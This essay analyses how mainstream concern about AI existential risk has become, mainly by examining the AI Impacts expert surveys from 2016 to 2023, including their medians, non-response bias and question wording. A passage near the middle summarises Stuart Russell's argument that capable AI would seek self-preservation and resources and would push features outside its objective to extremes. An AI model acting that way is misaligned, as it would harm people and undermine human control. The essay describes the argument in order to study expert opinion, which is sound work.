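# Measuring how mainstream concern about existential risk from AI has become

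## What "mainstream" can mean and what can be counted

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. For a long time the idea interested few people outside philosophy, computer science and fiction. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was distributed. They wrote that some people were concerned about superintelligent machines, while others ignored the matter or considered it science fiction. By November 2026, the extinction question had moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

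AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues what they expect from the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over the same seven years, existential risk from AI went from obscurity to government summits and front pages. Either something other than expert opinion brought it that attention, or expert opinion changed in a way the median does not show.

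Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the year Stephen Hawking gave his warning on the BBC. The first ESPAI followed in 2016 and the second in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction that May. The third ESPAI ran in October 2023, and the AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in November. Further summits met in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and AI Impacts ran the fourth ESPAI in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, came out in July. In September 2026, a researcher gave the warning reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026),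 the news site Axios published an explainer, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and executives made the calls for a coordinated slowdown that Huamani (2026) collected in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

### Five meanings of one word

People who argue that concern has become mainstream often combine different kinds of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to a broad consensus in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, is a significant threat. In one passage, it cites hundreds of signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's personal estimate of 20%, a survey in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.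 But the signatures show only how many people were willing to endorse one sentence, Bengio's estimate is one person's view, and 62% of the survey's respondents gave a figure below 10%. Together, this evidence shows considerable concern in several places but not a consensus.

It helps to split "mainstream" into five claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

Concern about existential risk from AI may be mainstream in the sense that many people believe the risk is real. Belief here means how probable or serious a person privately thinks the risk is. Nobody can observe this directly, but survey answers come closest because respondents do not have to defend them in public. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a US poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

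People may also rank the risk high among their worries. This is usually called salience, meaning how readily something comes to mind and how it compares with a person's other worries. Many people can believe in a risk without it being salient to them. When the 2023 ESPAI asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with wrongly set goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme concern", behind false information, inequality and biased systems, among others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also describes Americans as concerned that AI may take jobs, and as wanting to slow its development without stopping it. Salience is hard to measure because a question that mentions extinction brings it to mind. An open question, such as "What worries you most?", avoids this.

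Mainstream concern can also mean that people say publicly, under their own names, that they are worried. They may express this concern well after they begin to feel it. CBS News reported that an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The researcher may have believed this for years before saying it. If speaking out becomes less risky for people's careers, public warnings can multiply even if no one becomes more worried.

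Concern can be mainstream in the sense that institutions recognise the risk, meaning that governments and international bodies treat it as part of their work. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, is an example. Institutions can recognise the risk without agreeing on how large it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the possibility that AI will speed up its own development and reports that forecasters disagree about it. Asked whether progress in the next few years could squeeze six years of advances into two, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) 8%.

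Lastly, "mainstream" can mean that resources go to the problem. The share of ESPAI respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, so researchers' attitudes did change in this respect, even though the 5% figure did not. But people can want more research without anyone funding it, so opinion is a poor guide to resources, which have to be measured through budgets, staff numbers and published work.

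| What "mainstream" means | Closest indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many people believe the risk is real | Survey and poll answers | Depend on who answers and on the wording |
| They rank it high among their worries | Polls that ask people to name or rank problems; volume of news coverage | Swing with the week's events |
| They say so publicly | Signatures, named warnings | Show willingness to speak, which can change while belief does not |
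| Institutions recognise it | Declarations, laws, official reports | Diplomatic wording can cover disagreement |
| Resources go to it | Money, staff, papers | Labels are elastic, and the whole field is growing |

An indicator here is anything countable that serves as a sign of how widespread concern is. In the table's terms, the flat median measures belief in one professional group, while the summits show institutional recognition, so the two do not contradict each other. This does not explain how recognition and public expression could grow so much without a visible rise in the experts' typical estimate.

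Surveys, signatures and budgets can show how widespread concern about an AI catastrophe is, but not whether AI is likely to cause one. Grace and colleagues say explicitly that their respondents' expertise in AI research does not make them good forecasters, and that nobody should take their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology defends a narrower use, which is to refute the common assertion that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey can do this even if every probability in it turns out to be a bad forecast.

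### Reading a survey figure

Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because one very high answer pulls it up. Real answers are skewed in the same way. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes both the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2%. A writer could accurately cite the median to make the typical researcher look calm, or the mean to make the profession look alarmed.

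The median can also stay constant while a fair number of answers change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and many answers land on exactly 5%. Imagine 100 respondents, of whom 40 answer below 5%, 20 answer 5% and 40 answer above it. Nine people could move from the low group to the high group and the median would still be 5%. In ESPAI, however, the mean answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, so the constant median does not imply that concern rose undetected.

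The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answered it. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and about 15% responded. A low response rate doesn't distort the result if the people who answer have similar views to those who don't. If their views differ, the resulting error is called non-response bias. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI and half are not. If 15% of each half reply, the survey gets 75 worried answers and 75 unworried ones, which matches the group. If 20% of the worried and 10% of the unworried reply, it gets 100 worried answers and 50 unworried ones. The response rate is still 15%, but two-thirds of the sample is worried, compared with half of the group.

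A reader objected in the comments under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, because expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The response rate alone cannot show which worry is better founded, or whether either matters much.

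Answers can also change with a question's wording, order or format, even when its substance stays the same. This is called a framing effect. ESPAI asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, AI Impacts gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years. Other respondents were given fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the format probably caused the difference.

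The gap was much bigger when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but on full automation of all occupations only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The cause could be framing, but the occupations question also followed a series of questions about particular jobs, and respondents may have thought the two events less closely connected than they look. This is a reason to compare answers over time only where the wording has stayed the same, and to trust the direction of a change more than the level.

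The same question also gets very different answers from different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted the ESPAI extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so it doesn't represent any wider population, and the survey also changed the question's wording and collected answers in bands. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* posed the question to 241 language models, but their answers don't measure how many people are worried.

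ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, a survey that puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round as a rerun of 2016 and 2022 with almost identical questions. There were 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 1,580 in 2024. This design shows how a population's views have changed, but not whether any individual's have. Suppose 100 researchers all put the risk at 5%. Seven years later each of them says 11%, but 300 newcomers have joined the field and say 3%. The average is still 5%, although each of the original researchers has more than doubled their estimate. Something so extreme is unlikely to have happened in ESPAI, since seniority made little difference to respondents' answers in 2023, but the medians alone could not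 have ruled it out.

A panel asks the same people again, so it can detect when individuals change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and reports that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed roughly equally to the variation in forecasts. That uncertainty calls for caution even with a panel, because a person who is very unsure may give a different number next year without having learned anything. The report also dates from 2025, too late to show what individual researchers thought between 2016 and 2023.

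Counts of signatures, papers and jobs are hard to interpret without a denominator. *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models. If 5,000 people were eligible to sign, that is 23% of them. If 20,000 were, it is 6%. Even the right total wouldn't show how many of the others read the statement and declined, and how many never saw it. Growth over time also has to be compared with a total. If papers on AI risk go from 50 a year to 100 while all AI papers go from 5,000 to 20,000, the subject's share of the field falls from 1% to 0.5%.

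## Reading the surveys of machine learning authors from 2016 to 2023

For each round of ESPAI, AI Impacts invites people from a list of published authors, so it knows how many were invited as well as how many answered. In 2016 and 2022, the list covered two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2016 figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the 2022 figures from *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), and the 2023 figures from Grace and colleagues.

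| Round | Who received an invitation | Survey open | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 3 May to 28 June | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 12 June to 3 August | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 11 to 24 October | 20,066, of which 18,459 arrived | 2,778 | 15% |

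The 2022 survey reached only half of the authors because AI Impacts shared its addresses with another survey team. The 2023 survey drew on a wider pool, which seems to have had little effect on how well its results compare with those of other years. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found their opinions very similar to those of the full sample. Respondents from the old and new venues differed by about three months in their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

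Each respondent sees only some of the questions, assigned at random, which keeps the survey to about 15 minutes and lets AI Impacts test several wordings of the same question on comparable groups. In 2023, the question about the long-run impact of advanced AI went to everyone, and 2,704 people answered it. The question about when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible had 1,714 answers, and the one about public misunderstandings of AI had 671, because fewer people were asked them. Because the assignment is random, each group should resemble the respondents as a whole.

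In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a related one from 2019, and gave them the same questions they had answered before. It wanted to add a "matched panel", but the results page has no separate figures for this group, so the published series is still a set of cross-sections.

### The wording of the questions about catastrophe

The 5% figure comes from a question that AI Impacts has worded the same way each time. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and then say how good or bad they think its long-run effect on humanity will be. They divide 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), good on balance, more or less neutral, bad on balance, and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

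In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, the boxes for the five outcomes all start at 0, so someone who fills in only the outcomes they find likely leaves the rest at 0% without having thought much about them. A quarter of respondents that year gave "extremely bad" 0%. Some surely meant it, but others may have left the box alone.

The label is also vague, because extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome, and a respondent might have had a world war or a lasting dictatorship in mind. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that this ambiguity had bothered her in retrospect, so she added two questions that mention extinction explicitly. A version with a time limit followed in 2023. Each respondent gets one version at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "human extinction or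 similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause they give and in whether they include a deadline.

| Version | Cause | Deadline | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances causing" | none | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | none | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
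| Hundred-year | "future AI advances causing" | "within the next 100 years" | no such question | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* guessed from the 2022 results that much of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was for disasters on the scale of extinction, because questions explicitly about such disasters had similar median answers. AI Impacts is more cautious in its later FAQ. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments, and the answers do not show how respondents divided the probability between literal extinction and humanity surviving without power. The question covered both, so a headline that calls the 5% "the chance that AI kills everyone" overstates the result.

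The means are another reason to keep the two kinds of question apart. In 2023 the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" but between 14.4% and 19.4% for the extinction versions, although extinction seems to be only one of the extremely bad outcomes. The format may be responsible, because respondents divide 100% among five outcomes in the long-run question but enter a single number in an extinction question. Comparing the 14% mean from the long-run question in 2022 with the 16.2% mean from the general extinction question in 2023 would wrongly suggest that concern had risen.

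### Results by year

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
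| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The dashes mark figures missing from the 2016 paper, which gives only medians for the long-run question. Other publications give slightly different figures for some cells. AI Impacts first reported 2059 and 69% for 2022, and the date moved to 2060 after what Grace and colleagues describe as small changes to the code and data cleaning. For 2016, the original paper reports that 48% wanted more safety research, while later papers report 49%. A difference of one year or one percentage point between two articles about ESPAI therefore probably doesn't reflect a difference in what respondents said.

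In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Many people who expect AI to go well also worry that it could end in catastrophe, so a count that treats "optimists" and "worriers" as separate groups will be wrong.

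The median for "extremely good" halved between 2016 and 2022, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers became somewhat less optimistic. However, the halving and the unchanged 5% are both easy to overinterpret, for the same reason.

### Why the median stayed at 5%

The median stayed the same largely because so many respondents answer in round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. The median therefore falls among the 20% who answered at least 5% but less than 10%, most of whom presumably answered exactly 5%.

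The median stays at 5% as long as more than half of respondents answer 5% or more and fewer than half answer 10% or more. In 2023, 8% of respondents could have lowered their answers to below 5%, or nearly 12% could have raised theirs to 10%, without changing the median. In 2022, by contrast, 48% had already answered 10% or more, so the median would have risen to 10% if another 2%, about a dozen of the 559 people who answered the question, had written 10 instead of 5. Newspapers could then have reported that AI researchers' estimate of the chance of catastrophe had doubled since 2016.

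Something like this happened with the extinction questions. In 2022 the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general version. These probabilities are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise, since separate random groups of about 150 people answered each version, or could come from the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a broader event that includes it. Grace added that the median was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%. The larger 2023 samples support this. The share answering at least 10% was just below half for the general version (47%) and just above half for the loss-of-control version (51%). That four-point difference was enough to double the median, while the mean was only about a fifth higher.

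A group of ten people can show the opposite case, in which answers change and the median does not. These are their estimates, in per cent, in two rounds of an imaginary survey:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 60 | 5 | 14 |
| Round two | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 9 |

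The four most worried people have all lowered their estimates by between a third and a half. The mean falls from 14% to 9%, and the share answering at least 10% falls from four in ten to three in ten. The median stays the same because E and F are in the middle in both rounds and gave the same answers each time. If E and F had said 10% in round one, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen by only one point, to 15%.

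The means in this example are the ones ESPAI found in 2022 and 2023. In the actual surveys, the share answering at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, which is too much to be explained by chance. With samples of this size, chance alone would typically shift it by about two points. The probability lost by "extremely bad" went to the middle of the scale. The mean for "on balance good" rose from 26% to 29%, for "more or less neutral" from 18% to 21% and for "on balance bad" from 17% to 18%, while the mean for "extremely good" fell from 24% to 23%.

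Some of the fall may come from changes to the survey rather than in respondents' views. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and half of that year's respondents rated a list of more everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the question about the long run. The completion rate also rose, from 73% of respondents in 2022 to 95% in 2023. It would therefore be rash to conclude that researchers became less concerned during the year in which ChatGPT came out. The published medians alone are not enough to tell whether concern rose or fell from 2016 to 2022.

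### Answers about the alignment problem and safety research

ESPAI also asks respondents about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why very capable AI might be dangerous, and their answers have changed a good deal. In the summary they read, Russell argues that a system's utility function, the measure of success it tries to maximize, may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. He adds that almost any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it finish its task.

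Russell then puts the danger in mathematical terms. Suppose a system can influence *n* features of the world, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other features to extreme values, since doing so doesn't count against its objective and may help achieve it. An AI that runs a power station and counts only output and fuel costs would let the river beside it get as hot as its cooling system required. The result may be very bad for people who care about something the objective leaves out, such as the fish. This is the alignment problem, which Russell sums up as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

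Respondents then say how important the problem is and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important problems in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Not a real problem, or not an important one | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| More or much more valuable to work on than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
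| Harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

For the first row, Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper gives the second-highest option as "important", while the later results pages give it as "very important". If the questionnaires differed in the same way, part of the rise in that row comes from the wording. The other rows changed in the same direction, though. In 2016, 63% of respondents thought the problem less valuable to work on than others in AI. By 2023 only 30% did, about as many as thought it more valuable.

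Support for safety research followed a similar path. The share of respondents wanting "much more" priority for it went from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022 and 34% in 2023. This question covers far more than existential risk. It defines AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems, and only one of the four standard examples, "Research on long-term existential risks from AI systems", concerns catastrophe. A respondent who cares only about making AI systems easier to interpret could answer "much more". Respondents also answer relative to current priorities, which change. If society was already doing more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, a respondent who said "more" both times wanted a higher level of research the second time.

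Nearly all of this change took place between 2016 and 2022. The second round closed on 3 August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so neither can have caused it. The researchers were already taking the alignment argument more seriously when most of the public knew little about the subject, and their answers were much the same in 2023, after a year of news coverage.

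AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the first round of its survey, mentions a perception, already common then, that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among AI researchers. It was hard to tell from public statements whether the concern was limited to a vocal minority or shared more widely. The survey suggested it was shared more widely, since about two-thirds of respondents rated Russell's problem at least moderately important. The same page also allows that the 5% median might only reflect people misusing small probabilities.

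Other answers make the profession look less alarmed. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, down slightly from 59% in 2022. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Many researchers evidently think that the risk deserves work, but not that the public has understood it or that the field should slow down.

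### Shorter timelines without higher stated risk

By contrast, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060, but then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds.

This date comes from averaging curves fitted to respondents' answers, not from taking a median of the answers. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance in 10 years, 50% in 25 and 90% in 60. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each person's pairs. They then average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. A change in anyone's curve shifts the average slightly, so the date doesn't tend to stay at a round number as the 5% does. The date does depend on the method. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey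 on Progress in AI* announced a later analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open code for readers who want to try other methods.

Even so, the shift towards earlier dates looks real. It was statistically significant among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and in 2023 even respondents asked in the format that produces later forecasts expected a shorter wait than the combined forecast of 2022. The size of the shift is less certain. The date by which respondents saw a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, which is still later than the 2025 of the first round. For 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved back. Respondents' views about the distant future were unsettled, and their forecast for full automation of all occupations went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116.

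Respondents did not state a higher risk, and the mean fell, even though they now expected such machines 13 years sooner. One might expect the earlier date to worry them more, since it leaves less time to make the machines safe.

Part of the answer is the wording of the long-run question, which has respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and say what happens then, without giving a date. Suppose a researcher thinks such machines would have a 5% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome whenever they arrived. If she raises her estimate that they will exist by 2047 from 30% to 50%, the chance that by 2047 the world has machines that will lead to such an outcome rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, but her answer to the survey is still 5%. Her answers to the general and loss-of-control extinction questions would barely change either, because those questions have no deadline.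 The hundred-year version might show the change, but there is no earlier round to compare it with, and a shift of 13 years makes little difference over a century.

The wording explains why the mean need not have risen, but not why it fell. Respondents may have thought that something else made up for having less time to prepare, such as new attention from governments or their experience with chatbots that mostly followed instructions. This is a guess, as ESPAI has no question about why people's views have changed. It is also possible that the people who shortened their timelines were not the ones who worried about the outcome. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether respondents with early dates give higher risks, although this would still not show who had changed their mind.

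The answers on Russell's problem suggest that researchers' concern was never strongly linked to their timelines. They came to rate the problem as more important and harder over the six years in which their timelines stayed about the same. When their timelines did shorten, their ratings changed little. The belief that advanced AI was near probably wasn't what persuaded them to take the argument seriously.

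### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. The AI Impacts FAQ still described them as coming soon that October. The year-by-year comparison here ends with 2023, the last round in the journal paper by Grace and colleagues, so anyone who cites that paper's 5% in late 2026 is citing answers from three years earlier.

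## Checking those surveys for bias from non-response and wording

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

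If many sceptics declined to respond, as Dietterich did, the respondents are more worried than the field as a whole. He and van Erven also objected to the questions, which could distort the result even if everyone had replied. Katja Grace answered most of these objections in AI Impacts' 2025 FAQ.

### How far the missing 85% could move the result

AI Impacts heard from 15% of the researchers it reached in 2023, and 58% of those who answered gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. That is about 9% of all the researchers reached. Based on the survey alone, the true share who hold this view could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the non-respondents hold it, to 94%, if all of them do.

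More respondents would not narrow it either, unless the response rate also rose. Grace told Scientific American that her team had tried to address earlier criticism by contacting more people at more venues. The larger sample reduced chance errors, but the response rate fell slightly. AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A normal response rate does not rule out bias, though, because other surveys may be biased too.

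Neither extreme is plausible, so it is more useful to ask how big a difference in response rates it would take to change the result. In the sample, people who answered 5% or more outnumber the rest by 58 to 42, or 1.38 to 1. Suppose they were *r* times as likely to respond as everyone else. If *p* is their true share among the researchers invited, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = 1.38 / *r*.

When *r* is 1.38, *p* is exactly one half. If *r* is any higher, fewer than half of the researchers hold the view, and the true median is below 5%. The same formula gives the response rates that would be needed for other true shares:

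| True share who would answer 5% or more | Response rate among them | Response rate among the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4% | 12.6% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 21.8% | 10.5% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 34.8% | 8.4% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 87.0% | 7.0% | 12.4 |

The 5% median is fragile, because a gap of five percentage points between the two response rates is enough to lower it. The finding that many researchers take the possibility seriously is much harder to explain away. If only one in ten did, AI Impacts would have to have heard from nearly nine in ten of them and one in fourteen of the rest. Non-response could also have made the median too low. Since 38% of respondents answered 10% or more, the true median would be 10% if people with lower estimates had been a little over 1.6 times as likely to respond.

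### Differences between respondents and non-respondents

A ratio of 1.4 is not unusual in this survey. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

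These gaps bias the results only where the groups also hold different opinions. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median chance of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Combining two groups with the same median, in any proportion, leaves the median unchanged, so the shortage of industry researchers cannot by itself have moved the overall median.

Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so their low response rate probably pushed the figures up. But only about one in ten of the researchers were women. Even if no woman had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, weighting the women who answered up to their proper share would lower the 58% only to about 56%.

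AI Impacts points out that a survey with a proper share of researchers from Asia would, by contrast, make AI look riskier. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. They also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others.

Mitchell suspected that busy senior people would ignore the survey and junior ones would fill it in. The citation figures support her on who responded, but the highly cited researchers who responded gave much the same answers as everyone else, with 59% of them giving an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more. Answers varied more with years of experience. The share was 54% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty, so the median for the most experienced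 group was just below 5%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority has little effect, which is fair overall, but a sample with more experienced researchers would have brought the share closer to half.

Mitchell also complained that the survey leaves out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and ethics. Correcting for non-response can't fix this, because people who publish only there received no invitation. The results describe authors at the six venues, a narrower group than "AI researchers" if that term includes specialists in AI ethics.

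Comparisons for other surveys were also fairly reassuring. For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country between 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences, found that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of productivity and citations) and more often worked in academia, but it reported no worrying level of bias. None of these comparisons can detect whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than unworried ones of similar age, seniority, country and citation count.

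### Whether worried researchers were likelier to answer

To prevent this, AI Impacts kept the subject vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so people who knew nothing else about the survey could not accept or refuse because of its questions on extinction. Some people did know more, since the emails included the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of press. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages give extinction little prominence, and that only four respondents in 2024 mentioned Grace by name in their comments. However, that count excludes anyone who recognised her and deleted the email.

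Even when the invitation is vague, people can still leave once they see the questions, as Dietterich did. In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, answered nothing. AI Impacts considers any resulting bias small, because people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third page mentioned extinction. But if all 492 would have answered below 5%, the share answering 5% or more would drop from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall below 5%. This worst case is unlikely, since people also close surveys because they are busy. If one in ten of the 492 would have answered 5% or more, the median would not change.

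Of the 2023 respondents, 95% reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer to the extinction questions would still be 5% in the worst case, where the least worried 5% of people dropped out and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the question. This rules out dropouts as the explanation for the 2023 result, but it is less reassuring about 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents did not finish.

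AI Impacts also concludes from the completion rate that not many researchers refused the survey because they expected questions about extinction. If many had, others should have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. But quitting a survey is a rather different decision from refusing to start one. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on it and is about to earn $50 has a good reason to finish that someone looking at an unopened email lacks.

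The $50 payment was a precaution against bias, because money attracts people who don't care about the subject. Before the main survey, Grace and colleagues offered it to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%, then extended the offer to everyone because the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. That higher rate alone doesn't show that the extra respondents think differently. To test this better, AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If reluctant researchers are less worried, the average estimate should fall as the payment rises.

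Critics have also suspected that the organisers' links to the AI safety community attract sympathetic respondents. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about extinction. All the combinations got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She calls this "not a careful scientific experiment", because she sent small batches and changed other parts of the email as she went. Even in a careful experiment, similar response rates wouldn't rule out bias, because a logo that attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones would leave the rate unchanged.

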